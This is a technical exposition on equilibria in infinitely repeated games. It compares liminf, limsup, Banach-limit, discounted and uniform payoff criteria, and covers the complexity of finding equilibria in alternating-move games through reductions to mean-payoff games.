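The theorem and the block schedule also cover games with infinitely many players. The blocks can favour player 1, then players 1 and 2 in turn, then players 1, 2 and 3 in turn, and so on, so that every player has infinitely many blocks. If a player has no single best cell, each of their blocks can use a better cell than the last. Nobody can scan an infinite table, so this only shows that an equilibrium exists.

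### Doubling blocks are too short

Velner's remark, as printed, uses blocks of 2^i rounds, but a short calculation shows that blocks of this length do not bring the players' averages up to their maximum.

By the end of block m, the number of rounds played is

2 + 4 + … + 2^m = 2^(m+1) − 2.

The player whose block has just ended has also had every k-th block before it, so the number of rounds in that player's favour is

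2^m + 2^(m−k) + 2^(m−2k) + …, which is approximately 2^m / (1 − 2^(−k)).

Dividing by the number of rounds gives the player's share at its peak, which tends to

(1 − 1/2) / (1 − 2^(−k)).

This is 2/3 for two players, 4/7 for three and 16/31 for five, and it approaches 1/2 as the number of players grows.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Row's best cell, where Row defects and Column cooperates, pays (5, 0). Column's best cell pays (0, 5). With doubling blocks, the share of rounds in which a player has received 5 rather than 0 repeatedly peaks at about two thirds, so each player's limsup payoff is 10/3.

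This is not an equilibrium. Suppose Column defects in every round while Row keeps to the schedule. Column still gets 5 in Column's own blocks, but now gets 1 instead of 0 in Row's. The limsup rises to

(2/3) × 5 + (1/3) × 1 = 11/3.

The players could prevent this by threatening to defect forever, which would limit a deviator's payoff to 1. But the equilibrium payoffs would then total 20/3, while longer blocks give a total of 10.

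Increasing the factor from 2 to a larger constant r does not solve the problem, because the peak share becomes (1 − 1/r)/(1 − r^(−k)), which is still less than 1. For two players it is r/(r + 1). With r = 99, always defecting raises a player's limsup from 4.95 to 4.96, so the schedule is an ε-equilibrium for ε = 0.01 but not an exact equilibrium.

To reach a share of 1, the ratio between successive blocks has to grow without limit. One suitable choice is i! rounds for block i. For m ≥ 2, the blocks before block m contain at most 2 × (m−1)! rounds in total, so block m makes up at least

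m! / (m! + 2 × (m−1)!) = m / (m + 2)

of all the rounds so far, which tends to 1. Blocks of 2^(i²) rounds also work, and much faster. The next table gives the average payoff, at the end of each block, of the player whom the block favours. The players start with Row's best cell and then alternate.

| Block just finished | 2^i rounds | i! rounds | 2^(i²) rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
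| 2 | 3.33 | 3.33 | 4.44 |
| 3 | 3.57 | 3.89 | 4.85 |
| 4 | 3.33 | 3.94 | 4.96 |
| 5 | 3.39 | 4.15 | 4.99 |
| 6 | 3.33 | 4.27 | 5.00 |
| 10 | 3.33 | 4.54 | 5.00 |

If block i lasts 2^(i²) rounds, the average passes 4.99 after about 34 million rounds. If it lasts i! rounds, this takes about 500 blocks, and block 500 alone lasts 500! rounds, a number with 1,135 digits. The limsup is 5 in both cases, because it doesn't depend on how long the average takes to approach 5.

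A player who always defects now gains nothing in the limit. The deviator still gets 1 instead of 0 during the other player's blocks, but by the end of the deviator's own next block, those blocks make up a negligible share of the game. So the limsup is 5 with or without the deviation.

Velner's conclusion still holds after the correction, because longer blocks do not make the cells harder to find. *The Complexity of Multi-Mean-Payoff and Multi-Energy Games* (Velner, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2012) uses sufficiently long blocks in a similar proof. If L rounds have passed and payoffs lie between −W and W, the next block lasts at least L × W/α rounds, where α is a tolerance that halves after each full cycle. The earlier rounds can then lower the average by at most α. Because α shrinks to 0, the ratio of a block's length to the number of rounds before it grows without limit.

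### Payoffs that no mixture of outcomes can give

The main objection to the construction is that its payoffs are not feasible. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with blocks of length i!, the limsup payoffs are (5, 5), which sum to 10, but no cell of the table has payoffs that sum to more than 6. The same play gives (0, 0) under liminf, because each player's average drops back towards 0 during the other player's blocks.

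In every round of this play, the two players' payoffs sum to 5, whereas they would sum to 6 under mutual cooperation. Their combined average is therefore lower than under mutual cooperation at every date, even though the sum of their limsup payoffs is higher. Their discounted averages also sum to 5 for any common discount factor.

Because the players' peaks need not occur at the same time, the inequality for liminf averages is reversed for limsup:

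limsup (x + y) ≤ limsup x + limsup y.

Here the left side is 5 and the right side is 10.

The set of equilibrium payoffs grows accordingly. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, every pair (a, b) with both entries between 1 and 5 is an equilibrium payoff under limsup. To get (a, b), the players alternate, in ever longer blocks, between cycles of outcomes that approximate two points. The first point lies on the line between (1, 1) and (5, 0) and has first entry a and second entry at most 1. The second lies on the line between (1, 1) and (0, 5) and has second entry b and first entry at most 1.

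Row's average then peaks at a and Column's at b. If either player deviates, the other defects forever, which holds the deviator to 1. A player can secure 1 by always defecting, so no equilibrium can give less than that, and no play can give more than 5.

The equilibrium payoffs therefore fill a square with an area of 16. When the averages have to converge, the folk theorem gives only a region inside that square with an area of 20/3. Sorin thought that even this smaller set seemed too large, and limsup makes it 2.4 times as large, so the theory allows almost any outcome and predicts very little.

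Defenders of limsup can reply that a player's utility describes only that player's own stream. The pair (5, 5) means that Row's average and Column's average each return to nearly 5 infinitely often, though not necessarily on the same dates. The players' peaks do not need to coincide, because checking for an equilibrium only requires comparing each player's stream with the alternatives available to that player.

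With infinitely many players, everyone can sometimes win the repeated game even without limsup, although they cannot all win the same round. In an example that Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues discuss, players numbered 0, 1, 2, … each choose 0 or 1 in every round, and each wants to be in the minority. A player wins the repeated game by being in the minority in all but finitely many rounds, a condition much like liminf. Suppose player i chooses 0 for the first i rounds and 1 from then on. In every round only finitely many players choose 1, so they are the minority and everyone else loses the round. But each player eventually joins the minority for good, so all of them win the repeated game. With finitely many players this could not happen, because after some round everyone would have to be in the minority at once.

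The reply is convincing for the equilibrium itself, because Row has no reason to leave the schedule if Row ranks plays by their limsup. It is less convincing for Velner's definition of an optimal equilibrium, which adds up the players' utilities. When the utilities refer to different dates, their sum does not measure what the players have together at any date. Ranking plays by this sum puts the alternating blocks above mutual cooperation, although the blocks give the players less in total at every date.

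Another weakness of the schedule is that only indifference keeps the players to it. If Column defects in every round, Column's limsup stays at 5 and Column gets 1 instead of 0 throughout Row's blocks, while Row's limsup falls from 5 to 1. Column would deviate if it cared even slightly about its low payoffs. Adding a threat of permanent defection solves this, because deviating would then lower Column's limsup to 1. The players would be wise to make such threats, even though equilibrium doesn't require them here.

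### The shortcut needs every player to use limsup

In Matching Pennies, two players who both use limsup can each get 1 by alternating between matching and not matching in sufficiently long blocks. The same method works in any two-player zero-sum game, so the scan solves even the zero-sum alternating-move games that Velner proves hard under liminf.

If Row uses limsup and Column uses liminf, the repeated game remains zero-sum. Row can no longer get its best cell unless Column accepts its worst, and in equilibrium Row gets the value of the game and Column gets its negative. Finding an equilibrium requires computing that value, which in an alternating-move game means solving a mean-payoff game on a graph. Velner notes that such games are equally hard under limsup and liminf. So in a two-player zero-sum game, one player using liminf is enough to make an equilibrium as hard to find as it was before.

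## Rules that avoid the choice between liminf and limsup

Liminf and limsup differ only for streams whose running average has no limit. Game theorists have found several ways to handle such streams without choosing either one. The doubling-block stream, whose average swings between 1/3 and 2/3, is a good test of these methods.

### Leaving the payoff undefined

The simplest option, which Roth and colleagues chose, is to define a player's utility only when the running average has a limit. The doubling-block stream then has no defined utility.

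If both players have finite memory, the running average of payoffs always converges, so liminf and limsup are equal. Hernández and Solan (2018), in *Bounded Computational Capacity Equilibrium*, model each player as an automaton, a machine whose current state determines its action and whose next state depends on its current state and the opponent's action. If the machines have p₁ and p₂ states, there are only p₁ × p₂ possible pairs of states, so some pair must recur. Play then repeats in a cycle, which makes the running average converge. For two machines with 1,000 states each, the cycle begins within a million rounds.

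When strategies can use unlimited memory, the definition of equilibrium has a gap, because it compares the agreed play with every possible deviation, including those whose average payoff has no limit. Suppose the agreed play gives a player 0 in every round, and a deviation would give the doubling-block stream. The deviator's average would never fall below 1/3, but the rule cannot count this as a gain.

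Banning every strategy that might produce a diverging average does not work either, because convergence depends on all the players' strategies together. In Matching Pennies, suppose Column alternates between blocks of heads and blocks of tails, each twice as long as the last. Row's average has no limit if Row always shows heads, but it tends to 0 if Row tosses a fair coin each round. Against any pure strategy, Column can predict Row's next move and alternately match and mismatch it in blocks of doubling length, so the average diverges. The ban would therefore leave Row with no pure strategies.

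### Comparing two streams directly

A player does not need a number for each stream in order to choose between two of them. Under the limit-of-means relation, stream x is better than stream y if

liminf (1/T) × [(x₁ − y₁) + … + (x_T − y_T)] > 0.

The overtaking criterion, which Rubinstein used in his 1979 paper, drops the factor 1/T and compares running totals. It addresses his complaint that long-run averages ignore any finite stretch of time. For example, overtaking ranks a stream of a million zeros followed by 3 forever below a steady 3, while limit of means ranks the two equally.

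But overtaking is so sensitive that it fails to rank some regular streams. For example, a stream that repeats 2, 0, 0, 2 and a steady stream of 1s both have an average of 1, but the difference between their running totals cycles through 1, 0, −1, 0, so neither overtakes the other.

The limit-of-means relation ranks the doubling-block stream above a steady payoff c if c is less than 1/3, and below it if c is more than 2/3. It does not rank the stream against steady payoffs in between. These cases are not ties, because the stream is unranked against both 0.4 and 0.6, but 0.6 is better than 0.4.

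Defining an equilibrium then requires deciding how to treat deviations that the relation does not rank against the agreed play, and this brings back the choice between liminf and limsup. Suppose the averages under the agreed play converge. If a deviation counts as profitable only when the relation ranks it above the agreed play, the test is the same as Sorin's lower equilibrium. If the agreed play must be at least as good as every deviation, meaning that the liminf of its average payoff minus the deviation's is at least 0, the test is his upper equilibrium.

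Direct comparison also provides no utilities to add up, so Velner's definition of an optimal equilibrium no longer applies.

### Banach limits

A Banach limit extends the ordinary limit to every bounded sequence. Hillas and Liu (1995), in *Repeated Games with Partial Monitoring*, define it as a function L with these properties:

- L is linear, so L(ax + by) = aL(x) + bL(y) for any numbers a and b.
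- Removing the first term of a sequence does not change its L.
- L(x) is never greater than limsup x.

Applying the last property to −x shows that L(x) is never less than liminf x, so L(x) equals the ordinary limit whenever it exists. Removing the first term of 1, 0, 1, 0, … gives 0, 1, 0, 1, …, which must have the same value of L. The two sequences add up to 1, 1, 1, …, so L is 1/2 for each.

In a repeated game, the linear generalised limit L applies to a player's expected running averages. Because L is linear, it avoids several problems of liminf and limsup. In a zero-sum game, if Row gets c, Column gets −c. A player also can't gain by randomising between two equally good strategies.

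The drawback is that there are many Banach limits, and they disagree about the streams that matter here. The doubling-block stream can have any value c from 1/3 to 2/3. To build a Banach limit that gives it the value c:

1. Choose rounds T₁ < T₂ < T₃ < … at which the stream's running average approaches c. These exist because the average keeps passing close to every value between its extremes.
2. For any bounded sequence, take the mean of the √T_k terms that follow term T_k (rounding √T_k to a whole number). This gives one number for each k.
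3. Let L be a generalised limit of these numbers as k grows.

Removing the first term of a sequence changes each mean by an amount that shrinks to 0, so L stays the same. For the doubling-block stream, the running average moves by at most 1/T in round T. It hardly changes over √T_k rounds, so the means tend to c.

Step 3 needs a linear rule L that assigns a limit even when the means do not converge. The proof that such a rule exists uses the axiom of choice and gives no formula for it. A player can't compute the payoff for an arbitrary stream, and the definition gives no reason to prefer one c over another. If L assigns 0.4 to the doubling-block stream, it must assign 0.6 to the stream with ones and zeros exchanged.

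Banach limits are more useful in proofs. *Information Spillover in Multiple Zero-sum Games* (2021) studies equilibria whose expected average payoffs converge from the start of the game but may not converge after a particular history. The proof fixes a Banach limit to define a payoff after every history, then uses linearity to show that a player would have a profitable deviation if these payoffs did not behave as required. *Strong and safe Nash equilibrium in some repeated 3-player games* (2017) defines the players' payoffs with a Banach limit and uses its basic properties to prove that certain strategies are approximate equilibria.

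### Discounting by ever more patient players

If a player discounts with factor δ, the discounted average of a stream is

D(δ) = (1 − δ)(x₁ + δx₂ + δ²x₃ + …).

The discounted payoff D(δ) always exists and is additive across players. Sorin notes that a discounted game can be seen as a finite game of random length, where the players know the probability of each length but not the actual length. One could therefore define a patient player's payoff as the limit of D(δ) as δ tends to 1.

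D(δ) is also a weighted average of the running averages:

D(δ) = (1 − δ)² × (A₁ + 2δA₂ + 3δ²A₃ + …).

As δ approaches 1, the weight on any fixed set of early rounds shrinks to 0. So if the running average converges, D(δ) converges to the same limit. For bounded payoffs, Hardy and Littlewood proved the converse, that if D(δ) converges, so does the running average. Karamata's later proof notes that D(δ), D(δ²), D(δ³) and so on all have the same limit, and combines them to approximate an equal weighting of the first T rounds, with no weight on later ones.

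Discounting therefore gives no limit for any bounded stream that the long-run average could not already handle. For the doubling-block stream,

D(δ) = 1 − δ² + δ⁶ − δ¹⁴ + δ³⁰ − …,

which never settles but, for very patient players, stays within 0.003 of 1/2, completing one swing each time 1/(1 − δ) grows fourfold. In practice one could call this 1/2, but only because the blocks are short. With blocks of length 9, 81, 729, …, the running average swings between 0.1 and 0.9, and the discounted average between about 0.3 and 0.7.

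Another approach is to find the set of equilibrium payoffs for each discount factor δ and take its limit as δ tends to 1. Sorin gives an example in which this limit is smaller than the set of equilibrium payoffs under the long-run average. Players 1 and 2 each choose X or Y, and player 3 makes no choice. Player 1 gets 1 if the choices agree, player 2 gets 1 if they differ, and player 3 gets 1 only if both choose Y.

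Under the long-run average, players 1 and 2 can alternate between choosing (Y, Y) and choosing different actions, which gives all three players 1/2. Under discounting this fails, however patient the players are, because whoever is about to lose a predictable round can switch and win it, and the other player cannot then push the switcher's average below 1/2. In the only equilibrium, players 1 and 2 toss fair coins, and player 3 gets only 1/4. Sorin reports that this failure cannot occur in two-player games, or when some feasible payoff vector gives every player strictly more than the punishment value.

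The equilibrium strategies may also have to change with the discount factor. *Blackwell Equilibrium in Repeated Games* (2025) studies a more demanding concept, in which one strategy profile must be an equilibrium for all discount factors close enough to 1.

### One profile for every long game

In a uniform equilibrium, the players' average payoffs must converge, and the same strategy profile must be nearly an equilibrium in every long enough finite game.

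The Prisoner's Dilemma plan in which Row defects in every even round meets this condition if both players threaten permanent defection. Column's best deviation is to defect in an odd round, which gains 2 at once and 1 in the next round. After that, Column loses more than it gains under permanent punishment. Neither player can get more than 3 ahead in total by deviating, so the average gain over T rounds is at most 3/T. For ε = 0.01, 300 rounds are enough.

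The infinite horizon is then only a convenience, as Hillas and Liu show by adapting a result of Mertens, Sorin and Zamir. A payoff vector d is a uniform equilibrium payoff exactly when there are finite games with ε-equilibria whose payoffs converge to d as ε goes to 0. To prove the harder direction, they join these finite equilibria into one infinite play. The players repeat the first equilibrium many times, then the second, and so on, repeating each one often enough that a single run of the next is short compared with the rounds already played. In the limsup schedule, by contrast, each block is much longer than all the earlier blocks combined, and the averages never converge.

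The doubling-block stream cannot be a player's payoff in a uniform equilibrium but, as under limsup, a player receiving a steady 1/2 would deviate to get it.

The criterion tolerates small average gains. In a Prisoner's Dilemma of known length, Column's gain of 3 is the same after a million rounds as after ten, and the only exact equilibrium is mutual defection. In more general games, uniform solutions may not exist. Mertens and Neyman's theorem on zero-sum stochastic games assumes that the players observe the state and the past payoffs. According to *On values of repeated games with signals* (2014), a uniform value can fail to exist when both players have private information about the game, or when they receive only signals about each other's actions.

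### When the players cannot see one another's actions

Between 1989 and 1992, Ehud Lehrer published a series of papers on how much the lower, upper and uniform tests differ when players do not fully observe one another's actions. *Nash equilibria of n-player repeated games with semi-standard information* (Lehrer, 1990) considers players who learn only which group of actions each opponent's choice belongs to. Every upper equilibrium is a lower equilibrium, but not the other way round. Every Banach limit gives the same set of equilibrium payoffs as the upper test in these games, even though different Banach limits can assign different values to the same stream.

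Sorin gives Lehrer's formulas for upper and lower equilibrium payoffs. Let Cⁱ be the set of mixed action profiles in which player i cannot gain by an undetectable change of action. An upper equilibrium payoff is a weighted average of payoffs from profiles that belong to every Cⁱ. A lower equilibrium payoff need only be, for each player i separately, a weighted average of payoffs from profiles in Cⁱ. In both cases each player must also get at least the punishment value.

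The game of Chicken shows the difference. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight.

| | Column swerves | Column goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Row swerves** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Row goes straight** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

Suppose the players observe nothing, not even their own payoffs. No change of action can then be detected, so Cⁱ contains the profiles in which player i makes a best reply. The profiles in both sets are the equilibria of the stage game, which pay (1, 4), (4, 1), and, if both players toss fair coins, (2, 2). The upper equilibrium payoffs are the weighted averages of these three pairs, so the two players' payoffs never sum to more than 5. The best equal payoff is 5/2 each, which the players get by alternating between (1, 4) and (4, 1). Alternating is also a uniform equilibrium, because neither player can gain by deviating in any round.

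A lower equilibrium can give each player 8/3. The players alternate between two kinds of phase, each consisting of many three-round cycles.

| Phase | Two rounds of each cycle | Remaining round |
|---|---|---|
| Row makes best replies | Row swerves, Column tosses a coin: (2, 3.5) | Row goes straight, Column swerves: (4, 1) |
| Column makes best replies | Column swerves, Row tosses a coin: (3.5, 2) | Column goes straight, Row swerves: (1, 4) |

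Both kinds of cycle have an average payoff of (8/3, 8/3), so the players' expected averages converge to this. In the first kind of phase, Row can't gain by deviating, because each of Row's actions is already a best reply. In the second kind, Row can always go straight instead of tossing the coin, without Column ever finding out. This gives Row 4 instead of 3.5 and raises Row's average over the cycle from 8/3 to 3.

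Let each phase be so long that earlier rounds hardly affect the average payoffs. At the end of every phase of the first kind, Row's average is back near 8/3 whatever Row has done, so no deviation raises Row's liminf. The same holds for Column at the end of every phase of the second kind. The play is therefore a lower equilibrium. But Row's deviation has a limsup of 3, so the play is not an upper equilibrium.

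It fails under any Banach limit too. Row's average from deviating exceeds 8/3 by a third of the share of rounds spent in the second kind of phase, and Column's does by a third of the share spent in the first. The two shares sum to 1, so their Banach limits do too, and at least one player gains 1/6 or more by deviating.

The lower equilibrium's extra payoff depends on each player ignoring recurring opportunities to gain only because each one is temporary. This is hard to defend, which strengthens the case for judging deviations by limsup. *Correlated equilibria in two-player repeated games with nonobservable actions* shows that the Banach test also gives the same equilibrium payoffs as the upper and uniform tests when the players can coordinate through outside signals.

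Hillas and Liu extend Lehrer's result on correlated equilibria to signals that are partly random. In their analysis, a deviation is undetectable if it leaves the opponent's signals unchanged and the deviator learns at least as much as before. If the deviator learned less, the opponent could catch the deviation by requiring a response that depends on the missing information.

Sorin reports Lehrer's proof that the lower and upper sets are equal when two players each learn their own payoff after every round. In Chicken, a player's own payoff reveals the other's action, so the folk theorem applies and mutual swerving, with a payoff of 3 each, becomes an equilibrium outcome.

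### Equilibria exist under most long-run rules

One might avoid liminf and limsup for fear that games might have no equilibrium under them. *Existence of equilibria in repeated games with long-run payoffs* (Ashkenazi-Golan, Flesch and colleagues, 2022) removes most of this worry with a theorem on the existence of ε-equilibria for payoffs that depend only on what happens in the long run.

In the 2021 version of the proof by Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues, the players are numbered, and player i acts arbitrarily for a number of initial rounds that grows with i. After that, player i follows a strategy that secures almost the punishment value with probability 1. Only finitely many players have begun these strategies in any round, so earlier techniques for finite games apply. Each player's guarantee holds with probability 1 and there are countably many players, so all the guarantees hold together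 with probability 1. Some single play must therefore give every player almost the punishment value, and threats can sustain it.

The theorem allows each player a different payoff rule. For example, Row can use liminf, Column limsup, and a third player the liminf of the discounted average as δ tends to 1. The theorem does not cover discounting with a fixed factor, because early rounds then affect the payoff. It also does not automatically cover Banach limits applied to each play, because the resulting payoff may not be measurable, as it must be for expected payoffs to make sense. Hillas and Liu avoid this problem by taking expectations before applying the Banach limit. The theorem gives an ε-equilibrium for the infinite game but does not show that it is uniform.

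### Can every player get the table's maximum?

Under limsup, both players in the Prisoner's Dilemma can get 5 by alternating between (5, 0) and (0, 5) in ever longer blocks. Most of the alternatives rule this out for similar reasons. No outcome in the table has payoffs that sum to more than 6, so the players' running averages never sum to more than 6 either. If both averages converge, their limits also sum to at most 6. This bound applies to uniform equilibria and to the rule that leaves payoffs undefined when the averages don't converge, since both exclude the alternating play.

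For a Banach limit L, linearity gives

L(Row's averages) + L(Column's averages) = L(the sum of their averages) ≤ 6.

In the alternating blocks, the players' payoffs sum to 5 in every round, so their payoffs under L and their discounted averages also sum to 5. As δ tends to 1, each player's discounted average oscillates between values close to 0 and values close to 5, and one is close to 5 only when the other is close to 0.

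The argument for Banach limits requires both players to use the same L. If Row's L follows the running averages at the ends of Row's blocks, and Column's L does the same for Column's blocks, both players value the play at 5 and neither can improve on it. Each L is linear, but using two different ones allows the same infeasible payoffs as limsup.

Direct comparison has a different loophole. Under the limit-of-means relation, no deviation ranks above the alternating blocks, because the agreed play keeps returning to an average near 5, which no deviation can beat. If unranked deviations count as harmless, the schedule is an equilibrium, and one pass over the payoff table finds it. But the players do not really get 5, since the relation does not even rank the schedule above a steady payoff of 0. The schedule is also not the best equilibrium, because the relation ranks mutual cooperation higher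 on combined payoff. If the agreed play has to be at least as good as every deviation, the schedule is not an equilibrium, because a player who always defects does better during the other's blocks.

Without these loopholes, equilibrium utilities in a two-player zero-sum game must sum to 0, so computing them means computing the game's value, as under liminf.

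## Finding the best equilibrium under liminf

Under liminf, finding the best equilibrium means computing the punishment values and then searching for the best play that threats can sustain. In alternating-move games the search is easy, and computing the punishment values is exactly as hard as solving mean-payoff games.

### Games in which players take turns

Roth, Balcan and colleagues (2009) begin *On the Equilibria of Alternating Move Games* with two gas stations across the street from each other, each able to see the other's price and change its own at any time. They also cite Yahoo's early ad auctions, where bidders kept adjusting their bids in response to one another and prices moved in cycles.

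In the formal model, k players, each with n actions, repeatedly take turns in a fixed order. Only one player can change action in any round, and everyone's latest actions determine that round's payoffs. Suppose two players are cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Column defects on its turn. Column gets 5 for one round. If Row then defects too, both get 1 from that round on.

Velner represents such a game as a graph. A position consists of everyone's latest action and whose turn it is, so there are k × n^k positions with n moves from each. Each move has k weights, the payoffs of that round. An infinite play is an infinite path through the graph. For five telecommunication providers with ten prices each, the graph has 500,000 positions and 5 million moves, small enough to store on a laptop.

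### What each player can secure

We find player i's punishment value by treating all the other players as a single opponent whose only goal is to keep player i's long-run average low. This gives a mean-payoff game, in which two players move a token along the edges of a finite graph, one trying to maximise the average weight of the edges it crosses and the other trying to minimise it. Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski proved in 1979 that both players have optimal deterministic strategies that depend only on the token's current position.

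Punishers therefore never need to randomise in an alternating-move game. In Matching Pennies with simultaneous moves, Column has to randomise to hold Row to an average of 0. If the players take turns, Row makes the coins match on Row's moves and Column makes them differ on Column's moves, so Row's average is 0 without either player randomising.

The punishment value is also the same from every position. Each of the other players gets a turn between two of player i's turns, so from any position they can together switch to whichever combination of actions is worst for player i.

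### Which payoffs an equilibrium can give

Velner proves that a list of payoffs t, with each t_i at least player i's punishment value ν_i, is the payoff of a pure-strategy equilibrium exactly when some infinite path in the graph has those liminf averages. The proof is the same as for the folk theorem. If player i leaves the path, the other players switch to the minimising strategy from player i's mean-payoff game. Also as in the folk theorem, no equilibrium gives player i less than ν_i.

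The search for the best path is a linear program, which means maximising a linear function subject to linear constraints, and polynomial-time algorithms for this exist. Any player can repeat an action, so the players can stay in one cell of the payoff table long enough to make the rounds spent switching negligible. They can therefore reach any weighted average of the cells, as they can when they move together. Let p(a) be the share of rounds that they spend in cell a, and u_i(a) player i's payoff there. The program is:

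maximise the sum over all cells a of p(a) × (u_1(a) + … + u_k(a)),

subject to: the sum over a of p(a) × u_i(a) ≥ ν_i for every player i,

with shares that are non-negative and sum to 1.

Velner writes the constraints for the graph itself, using a method that Ummels and Wojtczak developed in *The Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Limit-Average Games* (2011). The method also works when players cannot stay where they are.

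In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player's punishment value is 1 whether the players take turns or move simultaneously. Threats can therefore sustain permanent cooperation, and the best total payoff is 6 under liminf, compared with 10 under limsup.

The punishment values do not affect that answer, but they matter if Row gets 7 instead of 5 for defecting against a cooperator. The cell (7, 0) then has the highest total, but Column gets nothing there and needs an average of at least 1. Mutual cooperation in a third of the rounds gives Column that much with the smallest loss in total payoff, since each such round gives Column 3 and lowers the total by 1. The best equilibrium has average payoffs (17/3, 1), a total of 20/3. If Column's punishment value were higher by some amount, the best total would fall by a third of that amount, so computing the best total exactly requires knowing the punishment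 value exactly.

The full algorithm solves k mean-payoff games, one for each player, and then one linear program, so the whole problem is in P if mean-payoff games are. It only needs to search paths, because Velner proved that randomising cannot raise the best total.

The method also shows that deciding whether some equilibrium has a total payoff of at least s is in NP ∩ coNP, so the problem is unlikely to be NP-complete. Both "yes" and "no" answers have short proofs, which give, for each player, one optimal strategy for the maximiser and one for the minimiser. Together, the two strategies prove that player's punishment value. A computer can check them quickly because fixing one side's strategy leaves only the other side's choices open. The linear program then uses the punishment values to give the answer.

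### Two-player zero-sum games are already as hard

Roth and his co-authors conjectured that a polynomial-time algorithm could find exact equilibria. Velner shows that such an algorithm, even one limited to two-player zero-sum games, could be used to solve every mean-payoff game. Every equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game has a payoff equal to the game's value, so the difficulty does not come from having to choose a good equilibrium.

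A mean-payoff game differs from a two-player alternating-move game in two ways. Its graph may lack some edges, whereas players of a repeated game can always choose any action. Also, moving from x to y can have a different weight from moving from y to x, whereas a cell of a payoff table gives the same payoffs regardless of who moved last. The reduction removes these differences one at a time.

For the missing edges, Velner relies on a 2012 theorem of Krishnendu Chatterjee, Monika Henzinger and colleagues, which shows that mean-payoff games are no easier when every position of each player has an edge to every position of the other. Adding the missing edges with very bad weights would not prove this, because crossing such an edge once does not change a player's long-run average.

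The weights then become symmetric in two steps. Let W be the largest weight in absolute value.

1. Add W + 1 to every move of the maximiser and subtract W + 1 from every move of the minimiser. The players alternate, so these changes cancel and no long-run average changes. All the maximiser's moves now have positive weights and all the minimiser's have negative ones.
2. For each pair of positions, add the weights of the move there and the move back. If the sum is at least 0, give both directions the maximiser's weight. If it is negative, give both the minimiser's.

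In the following example, the maximiser moves from a and b, the minimiser moves from c and d, and W = 2.

| Pair | Maximiser's move, before and after step 1 | Minimiser's move, before and after step 1 | Round trip | Symmetric weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, c | 2 → 5 | 1 → −2 | 3 | 5 |
| a, d | −1 → 2 | 0 → −3 | −1 | −3 |
| b, c | 0 → 3 | −2 → −5 | −2 | −5 |
| b, d | 1 → 4 | −1 → −4 | 0 | 4 |

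The maximiser wins if they can secure an average of at least 0. A winning strategy that depends only on the current position never uses a move whose round trip is negative, such as a to d, because the minimiser could go straight back every time and make the average negative. Step 2 therefore doesn't change any of the strategy's moves. It can only raise the weights of the minimiser's moves, so the strategy still wins. The minimiser's winning strategies also still win, by the same argument with the roles exchanged.

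Step 2 can change the game's value but not its winner. In the example, the maximiser's best strategy is to go from a to c and from b to d. Before step 2, this secures 0, because the minimiser can keep returning from d to b. Afterwards it secures 1/4, and the minimiser's best reply is to lead the token through all four positions. The change is harmless because Uri Zwick and Mike Paterson had shown that an algorithm for deciding the winner is enough to compute exact values and optimal strategies.

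Dividing the symmetric weights by 5 gives a payoff table with entries between −1 and 1. The maximiser's actions are c and d, and the minimiser's are a and b. Given an equilibrium of this repeated game, we can tell who wins the original mean-payoff game.

These hardness results are all relative to the difficulty of solving mean-payoff games. For any number of players from two up, a polynomial-time algorithm for solving mean-payoff games would give one for finding exact equilibria, and vice versa.

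The choice between liminf and limsup matters so much for the computation because, under liminf, a play that is good for the group usually leaves some player tempted to deviate. To tell whether a threat would deter that player, we have to know how low it can push their payoff. Under the limsup schedule, no player gains by deviating, so threats are unnecessary.

### Approximate equilibria

Roth and colleagues gave an FPTAS for finding approximate equilibria with any number of players. The algorithm takes payoffs between −1 and 1, rounds them to multiples of the permitted error, and rescales them to small whole numbers. It then solves each player's mean-payoff game with Zwick and Paterson's pseudo-polynomial algorithm. Each player i follows the strategy that secures their own punishment value ν_i until someone deviates, and then the others punish that player. If each value is accurate to within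 ε/2, player i gets at least ν_i − ε/2 by conforming and at most ν_i + ε/2 by deviating, so no one can gain more than ε.

They use a strict test for deviations. A deviation counts as profitable if it puts the player more than ε ahead at infinitely many dates, as in a limsup test. The equilibria pass this test because permanent punishment is effective under it too.

The bound on the running time is roughly k^6 × n^(5k−4)/ε steps. This is polynomial in the size of the payoff table, which has n^k cells. But for the five providers with ten prices and an error of 0.01, the bound exceeds 10^27 steps.

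The equilibrium may also have a low total payoff. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the strategy that secures the punishment value is to always defect, so the algorithm finds mutual defection, with a total payoff of 2 instead of the 6 from mutual cooperation.

To find a better equilibrium, we could put the approximate punishment values into the linear program, but small errors in these values can have large effects. In a zero-sum game the two punishment values sum to 0, so if both estimates are slightly too high, no play satisfies the constraints. If the estimates are slightly too low, the program may allow a play that is far better than any equilibrium.

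Velner avoids this by comparing the result only with other ε-equilibria. Let OPT(ε) be the best total of any ε-equilibrium. If we mix an ε₁-equilibrium with an ε₂-equilibrium, each player's shortfall below their punishment value in the resulting play is at most the corresponding mixture of ε₁ and ε₂, so OPT is a concave function of ε. Since OPT is concave and totals lie between −k and k, raising the tolerance from ε to ε + ζ raises OPT by at most 2kζ/ε.

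Computing the punishment values to an accuracy of ζ = εδ/(4k) is then enough to come within δ of OPT(ε). For two players and ε = δ = 0.01, ζ is 0.0000125. Solving the linear program with each of these values lowered by ε − ζ gives the play. The whole procedure is an FPTAS, but the total it finds may be well above that of the best exact equilibrium.

Exact equilibria are easy to find in most two-player games, even though mean-payoff games are hard in the worst case. Roth and colleagues study n × n tables with random payoffs between 0 and 1. When n is large, almost every table has a cell that is very good for both players, and each player has an action that caps the other's payoff at a slightly lower level. Staying in the good cell and threatening to use the capping actions is an exact equilibrium, and it is close to the best one because both payoffs are close to 1. For n = 1,000 this works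 in about 95 per cent of tables, and the algorithm only has to try all combinations of four actions.

### Can one approximate the best exact equilibrium?

Velner also claims that no FPTAS can approximate the sum of the players' payoffs in the best exact equilibrium unless mean-payoff games are in P. The proof starts from a two-player zero-sum game and adds a "stop" action for player 1, a duplicate of an existing action for player 2, and a third player with only one action. When player 1 plays "stop", players 1 and 2 get 0 and player 3 gets 1. Otherwise, players 1 and 2 get their usual payoffs and player 3 gets −1.

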